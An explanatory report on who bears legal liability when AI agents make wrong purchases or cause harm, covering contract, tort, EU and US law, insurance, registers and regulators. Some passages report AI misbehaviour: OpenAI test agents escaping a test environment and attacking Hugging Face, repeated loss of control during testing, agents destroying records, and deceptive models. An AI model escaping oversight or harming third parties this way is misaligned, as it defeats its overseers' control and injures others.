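That trip is Wagman's example of a purchase that is "authorized, delivered, and wrong". In Goodwin's subtler example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every stated requirement but leaves only an hour to clear customs and check the bags in again. The passenger could argue that any reasonable instruction to book a flight includes the condition that she can catch it.

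This dispute is between the user and the provider, and Goodwin finds no statute that settles it. A court would have to consider what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. In *When the AI Purchase Goes Wrong*, FBT Gibbons asks whether such cases should count as fraud, user error, a design fault or something new. A design fault suggests the provider is liable, while a user error leaves the loss with the user.

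Even a user with a good claim may not find it worth pursuing. Participants at a Consumer Bankers Association symposium doubted that many consumers would sue over small losses, because of the cost and because many providers require arbitration and rule out class actions. Under British consumer law, the remedy is often a repeat of the service or a price reduction, which is little use to someone who pays £20 a month for an agent and has lost £2,000 on flights.

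Wagman suggests assigning each loss in advance to whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Card networks did something similar when they moved certain counterfeit-fraud losses to whichever side had not adopted chip cards, which gave both sides a reason to upgrade. The provider would pay for a misread date, because having the agent ask a question is probably the cheapest precaution. The airline would pay if it hid baggage terms from the agent. This rule is harder to apply than the chip-card rule, because judging whether an instruction was clear requires a record of the conversation, while anyone can check whether a terminal reads chips.

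### Responses in 2026

Visa now requires companies that provide payments through agents to register, verify the user's instructions, enforce the limits the user sets and keep records, according to Goodwin. Following these rules may protect a provider from network penalties, but it doesn't prevent a user from suing.

PYMNTS's *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (2026) reports that major US banks are detecting and removing outside agents that act in customers' accounts without the banks' permission. Removing these agents avoids some disputes but also stops customers from delegating tasks they may want done.

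There is no agreement on who should bear the losses. In November a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions, PYMNTS reports. FIS, a payments technology company, told a congressional hearing on 2 December that the rules of the payment system the agent used should determine who pays, according to PYMNTS's *FIS and Adyen Press Congress on AI Liability and Scam Warnings* (2026). FIS's approach would need little new law, but the same mistake could cost the user nothing on a credit card and the full price in stablecoins, and the agent might choose which to use.

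The Consumer Bankers Association prefers private rules covering banks, merchants and AI developers, and in January it thought immediate federal action unlikely. Officials have since shown more interest. *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce* (Pizzolato, 2026) reports that in June the acting head of the state's financial regulator spoke of maintaining long-standing consumer protections as AI use grows. By December regulators were reportedly examining whether banks' own policies on liability for agents were unfair (PYMNTS, *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies*, 2026).

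The table applies these rules to a purchase from a shop. These are the likely results, because courts have not yet settled most of these questions for AI agents.

| What the agent did | Contract, if the agent is a tool | Contract, if it is like a representative | Refund through the bank or card | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed inside the mandate, but the user regrets the purchase | Binds the user | Binds the user, because the agent had actual authority | Unlikely; British and EU buyers can cancel many online purchases of goods | Which unstated conditions a mandate includes |
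| Spent more than the limit | Usually binds the user, unless the shop knew or should have known about the limit | Binds her only if the agent had apparent authority or she keeps the goods | Unlikely on a US debit card; on a credit card it depends on apparent authority; in Britain and the EU it depends on the agreed form of consent | Whether giving an agent a card gives it apparent authority beyond its limit |
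| Misread an instruction | Binds the user, unless the shop should have noticed the mistake | Binds her if the agent's reading was reasonable or the shop had good reason to rely on it | Unlikely if the shop delivered what the agent ordered | How to judge a "reasonable belief" held by software, and what the provider owes the user |
| Believed a seller's lie | The user can probably cancel because of the false statement | The same, since deceiving a representative generally counts as deceiving the principal | Possible by card if the goods are not as agreed; doubtful for a bank transfer that the agent sent | Whether fraud rules written for deceived people cover deceived software |

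## Who bears the loss when an agent does harm

An agent can harm people who never dealt with it. Suppose a landlord tells an agent to have the gas heater in one of his flats replaced for under $600. On an online marketplace, the agent hires an installer whose profile falsely claims a gas licence. He fits the heater badly, and carbon monoxide poisons the tenant. She had no part in the deal, so contract law gives her at most a claim against the landlord under her lease. For anything more she needs tort law, which makes people pay for certain harms whether or not they had a contract with the victim.

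| Possible defendant | In this example | What the tenant might argue |
|---|---|---|
| User | The landlord | He chose an unsuitable agent, or never checked whom it hired |
| Provider | The company that runs the agent | Its agent does not look up gas licences |
| Developer | The company that trained the model | Its model believes false credentials, and it gave no warning |
| Merchant | The installer | He did the work badly and lied about his licence |
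| Platform | The marketplace | It published his profile without checking it |

The installer is most obviously at fault, but he may have no money or insurance, so the tenant's lawyer will look at everyone else in the chain.

### Negligence, defective products and other people's acts

A person is negligent if he fails to take reasonable care and so causes a kind of harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, analyze AI agents under American tort law and identify two forms of negligence that could apply to users. A landlord who sends a general shopping agent to arrange gas work may be liable for choosing it carelessly. If he knew the agent had already hired two unlicensed builders and let it carry on, he may be liable for supervising it carelessly. Nobody has settled how much supervision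 is reasonable for software that makes hundreds of decisions an hour. A model that flatters or deceives its user is also harder to supervise than one that only makes mistakes.

Under strict product liability, the tenant has to prove that a defect in a product injured her, but not that anyone was careless. She can sue any company in the supply chain. American law recognises defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. Every copy of an agent is the same, so she would probably attack the design or the warnings. Courts often judge a design by asking whether the maker could have used a safer one at reasonable cost, such as an agent that looks up licences. This test is close to asking whether the maker took reasonable care.

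She would also have to persuade an American court that the agent is a product. Software has features of both products and services, and courts usually apply negligence rules to services. Gabison and Xian think agents resemble services more as they become more autonomous. Other scholars they cite prefer strict product liability, because outsiders can't see how an opaque system went wrong.

Under vicarious liability, employers pay for wrongs their employees commit in the course of the job, however careful the employers were. They usually do not pay for the wrongs of independent contractors, so the landlord might escape liability for the installer's bad work. If a court treated the agent like an employee, the landlord would still have to pay for its careless choice of installer. But an employer is liable only if the employee did something legally wrong, and software has no legal duties to breach,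 so the court would have to ask whether a person who made the same choice would have been negligent.

### What nobody could foresee

Hadfield and Koh observe that few legal systems make people pay for harm they could neither foresee nor avoid. Strict product liability comes closest, but even it has exceptions, such as when a consumer behaves in a way the maker could not have predicted. The rules on authority protect a human agent's principal in a similar way. A user who gives an AI agent broader instructions can foresee less of what it will do.

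How far unforeseeability protects a defendant depends on how narrowly the court describes the harm. The landlord could not have foreseen that the agent would hire this particular man, but he could have foreseen that it might hire someone unqualified, and courts usually ask only about the general kind of harm. The provider's excuse is weaker still, because it sees thousands of jobs and can know that about 2 per cent go wrong, even if it can't predict which ones. The excuse is strongest when agents do something no one has seen software do before, and the first victims might then get nothing.

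### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply?

Wagman's rule for bad purchases puts each loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. This is an established idea in the economics of law, which Gabison and Xian trace to a 1972 article by Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed.

Suppose an agent makes bookings that cost $400 each, and 2 per cent fail and lose the user the full price, an average loss of $8 a booking. For $1 a booking, the provider can run a check that cuts the failure rate to 0.5 per cent. The user can check each booking herself, which takes $5 worth of her time and cuts the rate to 0.25 per cent.

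| Precaution | Cost per booking | Average remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $8 | $8 |
| Provider's check | $1 | $2 | $3 |
| User's check | $5 | $1 | $6 |
| Both | $6 | $0.25 | $6.25 |

(The last row assumes that the user catches seven errors in eight, whether or not the provider has already checked.)

The user's check prevents more failures, but the provider's is so much cheaper that using it instead halves the combined cost of checks and failures. If the provider has to refund failed bookings, it will spend $1 on its check to save $6. If the user bears the loss, she will sensibly spend $5 on hers to save $7, and each booking will cost the two of them $3 more than if the provider bore the loss.

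She could instead pay the provider an extra dollar to run its check. Coase argued in 1960 that if such bargains cost nothing, the parties would reach the cheapest solution no matter whom the law held liable. But she cannot easily tell whether the provider runs the check, so a provider that skips it can charge the same price. That is a good reason to make the provider pay for failed bookings.

Different numbers would reverse the answer:

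- **The user's check costs less than $2.** A screen that puts the dates and refund terms side by side might achieve this.
- **The provider's check costs more than $4, or leaves more than 1.25 per cent of bookings failing.** The second could happen if most failures come from facts that the user never mentioned.
- **The booking costs more than $1,600.** The user's check then beats the provider's, because the extra failures it prevents are worth more than the extra $4 it costs.

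For expensive bookings, however, it is better still for both the provider and the user to check. With the $2,800 flights from the family's trip, the total is $15 with only the provider's check, $12 with only the user's and $7.75 with both. If the law puts the whole loss on one of them, the other has no reason to check. Courts deal with this by reducing a victim's compensation when her own carelessness contributed to the loss.

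In the heater case, the tenant could have done little to prevent the poisoning. The marketplace may have been best placed to prevent it, because it could check the installer's licence once instead of leaving every agent that considered hiring him to repeat the check.

### Europe's new product liability rules

Europe has gone further than the United States towards making companies pay for harm from software without proof of carelessness. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the revised Product Liability Directive, defines software as a product. Its recitals, which explain how to read it, extend this definition to AI systems and to software that runs in the cloud. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date that the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* moved forward by one day.

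A company that sells an agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out, so it can't avoid liability by renting the model from someone else. The model's developer may also be liable as the maker of a defective component.

The tenant would still have to prove a defect, her injury and the link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. If her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court will presume a defect. The court must also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that a defect is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption. Wrongdoing by the installer does not reduce what the company owes her, and the company cannot exclude its liability in its terms.

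Under the directive's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. But the manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. This test also covers the time while the product remains under the manufacturer's control, so a provider that can update its agent cannot rely only on what scientists knew at launch. The defence becomes difficult to use once researchers have published a weakness, such as a model's tendency to treat invented awards as real.

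The directive has a larger gap for agents that mostly handle money, because it does not cover purely financial loss. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that the owner doesn't use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. It would cover the poisoned tenant, and perhaps a family whose agent deleted their only copies of their photographs, but not a family whose agent books the wrong weekend. The provider may be able to prevent a failed $400 booking at the lowest cost, but this directive does not make it pay for one. Customers may not recover the loss from their bank either. ActuIA reports that on 13 October, JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear the losses if they gave an agent their login details. *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase is also among the banks that block outside agents.

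Each country must pass its own law to put the directive into effect. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

### The AI Liability Directive that Europe dropped

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier for victims to prove. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

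In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, argued that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and that its manufacturer has to pay. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the EU already has a full set of rules in its AI Act. The act imposes safety duties on companies, with fines for breaking them, but it does not give victims a general right to compensation, so it only partly answers van Sparrentak's argument.

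The product directive may also fail to cover harm done during testing. A company may escape liability by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, and it could argue this about a model still in development. Van Sparrentak wants a liability law that covers development and testing. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, links the renewed debate to recent incidents in which agents caused harm, some of them during tests.

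### American state law

In the United States, most claims about harm from AI depend on state tort law. Under California's basic rule, as the state's Senate Judiciary Committee summarises it, everyone is responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. American courts generally do not award damages for purely financial losses under negligence or product liability, and leave those losses to contract law, so the user with the failed booking has much the same problem as in Europe.

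Since January 2026, California has barred defendants that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, under the section reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. A defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was more at fault. These defences limit what Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office calls "a simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). In the heater case, the provider could not argue that the agent chose the installer on its own, but it could argue that it had no reason to expect such a choice.

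Other state laws aim at prevention. The laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on the most powerful models focus on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law lost provisions on liability before it passed, according to Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025). The incident reports may still help victims by showing what a company knew.

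Members of Congress have proposed going further. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push to make the makers and users of advanced AI civilly and criminally liable. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a draft bill that would make it easier to sue developers for damages.

### California's case against OpenAI

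A California lawsuit is testing how courts treat foreseeability when agents act on their own. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, missed signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack, and has admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

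The state argues that OpenAI could have predicted an attack on someone, not that it could have predicted one on Hugging Face in particular. If courts accept that as enough, developers will seldom be able to call an agent's break-in unforeseeable.

OpenAI's spokesman said that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This argument could help OpenAI show that it took reasonable care, if its precautions were as good as its rivals', though American courts can find that an entire industry has been careless. It does not help OpenAI on foreseeability, because a problem that the whole industry knows about is easier to foresee.

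California is suing OpenAI over unfair competition and public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large. It wants the court to change OpenAI's practices, impose penalties and take away related profits. It is not asking for damages for Hugging Face, so even a complete victory would not decide when a victim can claim compensation. Using a company's own warnings as evidence against it may also lead other companies to publish fewer warnings.

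### When the defendant cannot pay

Winning in court is little use if the defendant cannot pay. Suppose a small company with $10,000 in assets runs its business through an agent. Each year the agent has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 million in harm, so the expected harm is $10,000 a year. The company cannot lose more than the $10,000 it owns, so its expected loss is only $100 a year.

Now suppose a $2,000 safeguard would cut the chance of the loss to 0.1 per cent. It would prevent $9,000 of expected harm but save the company only $90, so the company won't buy it. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this "judgment proof" problem in 1986. Stricter rules or larger awards do not solve it, because the company has nothing more to lose. Agents could make the problem more common by letting someone with little money place thousands of orders or manage other people's property.

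Compulsory insurance would get the victim paid, and it may also lead the company to take care. If the insurer can check whether the company has the safeguard, buying it cuts the premium from $10,000 to $1,000, leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, so the company will spend the $2,000. If the insurer can't check, the premium stays at $10,000 either way, and a fully insured company has no reason to buy the safeguard. The insurance has to be compulsory because a company that stands to lose only $100 would never choose to pay $10,000 for cover. Some companies would close instead of paying, but a business that can't earn enough to cover the harm it causes is probably not worth running.

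A bond is money that the company sets aside in advance for victims. It works well for small, frequent losses. A $20,000 bond would cover fifty failed $400 bookings, and users could draw on it without a lawsuit if its terms allowed. It is expensive for rare disasters. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, tying up $1 million costs $50,000 a year, five times the expected harm. The company could instead pay a surety, a firm that promises to cover its debts, but the surety would have to judge the risk much as an insurer does.

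When the liable companies are insolvent, the EU's product liability directive lets countries compensate victims through special schemes, preferably without public money. A scheme financed by a flat levy on the industry would also pay victims, but it would give a careless company no more reason to buy the safeguard.

### What insurers cover and exclude

These remedies require insurers willing to sell cover, and many are becoming more cautious. For years, ordinary business policies covered losses from AI because they did not mention it. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares this "silent AI" cover to the hacking cover insurers once gave by accident, before they excluded it and sold separate cyber policies.

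In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One, form CG4047, removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation "arising out of" generative AI. The form's definition of generative AI includes any trained model that can create text, images, audio, video or code, which is broad enough to include the agents discussed here. If the landlord's policy contained this exclusion, his insurer could argue that the tenant's poisoning arose out of the agent's choice, and the landlord would answer that it arose out of bad plumbing. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports a warning from John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

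Many insurance policies still don't mention AI, which Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, identifies as a source of disputes. Rooprai and Saini (2026), in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, explain that most cyber policies are written for a specific security event, such as an intruder gaining access. If an agent destroys records using access its owner gave it, that may not count as such an event. MSIG, QBE and Beazley are among the insurers reviewing their wording. Others, including Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL, sell cover for particular AI risks, such as false outputs and models that perform below expectations.

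Insurers have reason to be cautious, because one model's error can produce many claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers a thousand companies that each have a 1 per cent chance each year of a $1 million loss. If they fail independently, it can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than twenty. If they all use the same model and fail together, it will have no claims in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in claims in the other. The average annual loss is the same, but an insurer without enormous reserves would go bankrupt and leave the victims unpaid.

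Compulsory insurance is more practical at present for agents that do narrow tasks, such as booking travel, than for agents that can do almost anything. For narrow tasks, insurers can collect claims records and cap each loss.

### Should the agent itself be liable?

If it is hard to hold people responsible for what an agent does, the law could make the agent responsible instead. Hadfield and Koh compare such an agent to a corporation, which is also an artificial legal person. An agent with legal personality could sue and be sued in its own name. It would need to control assets that a court could seize to pay its victims. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a similar idea, a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots.

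The tenant could sue such an agent, which would have a known sum of money, for hiring the wrong man. She would not have to prove what the landlord or the provider could have foreseen. Businesses could also check the agent's assets before dealing with it, as they check a company's accounts.

In 2024, Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, made the more ambitious argument that advanced AI systems with goals of their own should be able to own property, make contracts and bring some tort claims. These rights, they argued, would give such systems more to gain from trading with people than from fighting them. The argument depends on the system caring about what it owns. There is little reason to think a shopping agent does, so taking its money would compensate a victim without deterring the agent from doing harm again.

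Company law may already allow software something close to legal personality. The American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that a person could form a limited liability company, write an agreement that binds it to follow a program's decisions, and then resign as its only member. Software would then control a company that kept its legal standing. Other scholars doubt that courts would accept this, and many states dissolve a company that goes too long without members. A person can avoid both problems by continuing to own the company and letting an agent make its daily decisions, and would generally risk only what the company owns.

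That protection is central to the case against legal personhood for agents. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in 2017 that people would use artificial legal persons to shield themselves from liability, and that victims would have nobody worth suing. In the earlier example, a business owner with $5 million who runs a risky agent in her own name bears the full $10,000 of expected harm. If she moves the agent into a separate legal person with $10,000 in assets, her expected loss falls to $100. She can also withdraw the profits each year, leaving victims with whatever remains. An agent that holds its money in a digital wallet could send it elsewhere before a court acted.

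Defenders can reply that ordinary companies create the same danger and that the law has ways to limit it. Courts can make owners pay when they have abused a company's separate status, but they rarely do. An owner also remains liable for her own negligence, but proving it again raises the question of what she could have foreseen.

Requiring a minimum level of assets or insurance would answer the objection more directly. If the law required $1 million of cover for this agent, the owner would have to pay about $10,000 a year, whether the policy was in her name or the agent's. Legal personality would then save the victim from having to work out whom to sue, but a register naming the person behind each agent could do the same without shielding that person from liability.

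## Registering, recording and licensing agents

Hadfield and Koh point out that markets already depend on registers of people and firms. China's Qin rulers imposed surnames partly to collect taxes, and American firms have to register with a state before they can sue in its courts. No equivalent exists for AI agents. One option Hadfield and Koh consider is to bar an agent from making contracts until an identified person or firm has registered it and accepted legal responsibility for everything it does.

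### What goes into the register

An entry in a register could describe a model, a customer's account or one running copy of an agent. A model is too broad, because millions of people may use it and only one of them may be using it for fraud. An account identifies the customer but may cover dozens of agents with different jobs. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the running copy, which it calls an agent instance. Each instance has its own user, tools, memory and history, so it can behave differently from other copies of the same model.

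Chan and colleagues describe separate components, such as IDs and certificates, and not one finished register. Suppose a woman has an agent sell refurbished washing machines for her. The components could fit together like this:

1. She proves her identity, for example with a national digital ID.
2. The register gives her running agent an ID, links it to her and records a public key. The agent keeps the matching private key.
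3. Her provider or an independent auditor adds signed certificates, for instance that a person reviews every sale above $500.
4. A buyer's agent asks her agent to sign a random number and checks the signature against the public key. A fraudster who had merely copied the ID would fail.
5. The buyer's agent reads the certificates and checks that nobody has cancelled them or the ID.
6. If the machine never arrives, the buyer asks for the seller's name, and the register reveals it if the law allows.

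The register shuts out a dishonest seller by cancelling the seller's ID. Any agent that checks the ID will then refuse to trade with that seller. But if buyers' agents download the list of cancelled IDs only once a day, the seller can keep cheating until the next download.

A certificate is only as reliable as its issuer. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, now TrustArc, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from its seal, and in 2009 Benjamin Edelman found that the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than those it had not certified.

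The buyer does not need to know the seller's name before a deal, only that someone has it. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold identities and release them when necessary, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. But the intermediary could leak them, and less anonymity could endanger some people and discourage whistleblowers. If an agent used the same ID everywhere, shops could combine their records of what its user buys, and attackers could learn which sites it visits and plant instructions there. A buyer's agent could avoid much of this by using a different ID at each shop, but a seller's agent has to keep one ID to build a record of honest trade.

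### Copies, new models and false names

Software strains this system more than people and firms do because it can be copied. If the seller makes a hundred copies of her agent and they share an ID, one stolen key compromises them all. If each copy gets its own entry, the register has to keep up with agents that may exist for only a few seconds. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, asked industry whether an agent's identity details should be fixed or last only as long as a task. A workable compromise is to give each copy a short-lived ID that points to the original agent. Chan and colleagues note that such links would help investigators when an agent splits a harmful job among sub-agents. Cancelling the original's ID could also cancel the IDs of all its copies.

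Replacing the underlying model causes the opposite problem, because the ID stays the same while the agent's behaviour changes. An update changed how Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved in the mock-shop experiments. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes treating the program as the identity, so that a substituted program fails a cryptographic check. This would catch a secret replacement, but every harmless update would also produce a new identity with no history. It may be better to keep the ID and let the certificates lapse whenever the model changes. The owner would remain responsible throughout, and buyers would know that nobody had tested the new version.

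Someone could also register many agents under false names. Chan and colleagues cite a US case in which prosecutors accused a man of collecting millions of dollars in royalties by having fake accounts stream AI-generated songs. Verifying the person behind each ID makes this harder, but a determined cheat could still set up several companies or pay other people to lend their names. The register would therefore have to record who controls each company, though this would not expose borrowed names.

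### How records keep sellers honest

A public record can deter cheating even when buyers won't go to court, and few will over a washing machine. Suppose the seller's agent makes $50 on an honest sale and $250 by sending a machine that doesn't work. Each buyer buys only once, so no buyer can punish the agent by taking later business elsewhere. Without a record, the agent makes the most money by cheating everyone.

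Now suppose that buyers can see how earlier sales went and refuse to deal with a known cheat. If each sale is worth 99 per cent as much to the seller as the one before, honesty is worth:

50/(1 − 0.99) = $5,000

Cheating is worth only $250, because nobody will deal with the cheater after the first fraud. Economists including Michihiro Kandori have shown more generally that records can sustain cooperation among strangers in this way.

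The result depends on buyers checking the agent's record. If one in five does not, the agent can cheat all of those buyers, and cheating is worth $5,200. People often don't check a stranger's history, but agents could do it with almost no effort, so records should work better among agents.

The result also depends on the agent being unable to start again after cheating. If a new ID costs $50 and buyers trust newcomers, the agent can cheat each buyer under a new name and make $200 a sale. Buyers who learn this will distrust newcomers, including honest ones. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in 2001 that, where people can easily change names, newcomers generally have to accept worse treatment until they earn trust. An entry fee of a little over $200 would also make cheating unprofitable here, but it would keep out small sellers. Friedman and Resnick's third option was to give each person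 one free pseudonym that they could never replace, with encryption to keep the person's real name private.

Old records can protect established sellers too. Suppose one seller has delivered working machines in 1,900 of 2,000 sales, or 95 per cent. A newcomer would manage 98 per cent but has no sales yet. If every buyer's agent picks the seller with the longer record, nobody finds out that the newcomer is better. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Koh and Li in which erasing records can prevent this kind of herding. A marketplace could also send a few orders to newcomers, though some of those buyers would get a worse machine.

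Long records can also hide recent cheating. If the established seller cheats its next 20 buyers, its score falls only to 94 per cent. A score based on the last 50 sales would fall to 60 per cent or less. Unlike a permanent blacklist, shorter records also let an agent recover from an accidental breach.

Forgetting has to follow fixed rules, however, not the seller's wishes. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Harry Pei in which participants can manipulate their own records. In the model, cooperation always breaks down if participants are long-lived, but sometimes survives if their lifespans are moderate. Software has no natural lifespan, so this is a strong argument for having someone else keep the record. One owner's agents could still forge praise by buying from each other and reporting excellent service, but a register that links both agents to the same owner could discount those sales.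 Hadfield and Koh also ask whether agents should be able to sell their records, as a shop's owner can sell its name. If they could, a cheat could buy a good reputation and exploit it.

### Licences and approved places to trade

An agent's good record in one field is weak evidence that it will do well in another. The landlord's shopping agent could have made a thousand sensible purchases before it hired an unlicensed gas installer. Hadfield and Koh suggest a digital version of occupational licensing, in which agents would need special training to work in fields such as law, finance or critical infrastructure. Governments or private bodies could set the tests.

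Licences have to be checked where the agent acts, because a general-purpose agent can go from ordering groceries to booking gas work in one conversation. A marketplace for installers could refuse bookings from agents without the right licence. Licensing tests would favour large providers. If a test costs $1 million, a provider with 10 million users pays 10 cents per user, while a startup with 10,000 users pays $100 per user. Retesting every updated model would multiply both figures. Cheaper tests for agents with low spending limits would help startups but provide less assurance.

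The evidence on licensing human workers is a reason for caution about licensing agents. A 2015 White House report found that stricter licensing usually came with higher prices, and that most research did not find better quality.

Hadfield and Koh also suggest building agents that can trade only on approved platforms or under approved protocols. The platform could then monitor their trades and make them disclose information to one another, which might reveal faults that no test had anticipated. Chan and colleagues propose separate channels for agents, so that a website could shut out agents in an emergency while people kept shopping. Faster access could be an incentive to use these channels. They warned in 2025 that the opportunity to set up such channels might not last, because agents that can use ordinary websites don't need them. Perplexity's agent has since shopped on Amazon through the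 ordinary site.

Approval would also give a platform power over its competitors' agents, and Amazon already blocks some of them. An open protocol that any shop can adopt reduces this risk. Licences seem worth requiring where one mistake can poison someone. For thousands of small purchases, monitoring is probably enough, because mistakes show up quickly and a refund can correct them.

Some people will ignore all these systems. Anyone can download an open model, modify it and run an agent at home. A register could still be useful if most buyers refused to deal with unregistered sellers, much as browsers warn users about insecure websites. Courts could add pressure by declining to enforce unregistered agents' contracts, but that would not deter a thief who takes stablecoins and disappears. Buyers also need to recognise that they are dealing with an agent before they can refuse it. NIST's *Back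 to the Future* warns that firms may be unable to tell an agent from its user if the user has given the agent a password.

### How open the border should be

Tighter rules on where agents trade could also separate their economy from everyone else's. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "sandbox economy" for linked digital markets in which agents trade with one another. They classify these economies by whether someone designed them or they arose spontaneously, and by their permeability, meaning how much they and the wider economy can affect each other.

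| | Open border | Closed or nearly closed border |
|---|---|---|
| Designed | Project Deal, where agents traded employees' real belongings | A simulated market such as Magentic Marketplace |
| Arose by itself | Shopping agents buying from ordinary websites | Agents trading mostly with one another because dealing with people is awkward |

Tomašev and colleagues expect that, without deliberate action, a large agent economy will emerge with an open border, meaning that agents will take part in the existing economy. They consider a completely sealed agent economy useless because agents must deal with people and ordinary businesses to be of value. The realistic choice is how open to make the border. This could vary by sector, and agents for high-risk work could start in a sealed test environment.

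The separate agent currency that Tomašev and colleagues suggest would make it possible to limit how much money crosses that border. Suppose agents trade data and computing in credits worth a dollar each, and a fault leads them to pay a fraudulent seller 40 million credits in an hour. The operator notices within a day. If the seller can exchange credits freely, it leaves with $40 million. If the exchange pays each owner at most $2 million a day, the seller can withdraw only $2 million and the operator can return the rest. The limit needs a reliable register, because a seller with 20 false identities could withdraw the full amount.

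This protection would burden honest sellers. A seller that had earned 10 million credits would need five days to withdraw them, even if its electricity bill was due the next day, and might raise its prices to cover the delay. The gate also stops only money, so it would not prevent losses outside the border when agents give their users bad financial advice.

No single company can decide how open the whole border is, and a platform that limits withdrawals may lose sellers to one that doesn't. Tomašev and colleagues therefore see making the border less open as a collective action problem, which makes an open, unplanned border more likely.

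### What public bodies had done by December 2026

Most official measures aimed specifically at agents are guidance, though some of that guidance explains older laws that do bind companies. In the United States, NIST writes standards and guidelines but does not regulate companies. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (February 2026) covers voluntary guidelines, open protocols and research into how agents prove their identity.

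Booth and colleagues' draft on identity came out the same month and drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The project it proposes would show organisations how to identify their own agents, limit their access and log their actions. Later work may cover outside agents from untrusted sources, so the project would not yet help a shop deal with a stranger's agent. In November the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed it as soliciting comments. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's term for "AI".) *AI Identity* (2026), an April survey, found no federal law on AI identity.

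Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer law. Its guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), states that a business is responsible for its agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. It says businesses should tell customers about the agent where this might affect their decisions, train it to respect customers' rights, monitor it and correct problems quickly. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* points out that the guidance is not legally binding. However, businesses that break the underlying law can be fined up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

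The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) says that reliable ways to verify an agent's identity and authority are essential, and suggests that Britain's digital identity scheme could help. It also opposes "heavy-handed, sweeping regulation" as a threat to innovation. When Meta launched Muse in Britain on 24 November, the CMA (2026) repeated that existing consumer law applies.

The CMA works on agents with the regulators for finance, data protection and communications. Their joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), explains how existing law applies to personal agents. In November they wrote to ministers about what they expect from firms, and complained that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*). Loosemore wants the government to decide how agents may use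 public services before technology companies decide for it. The financial regulator also said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers, and gave firms examples of good and poor practice (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*).

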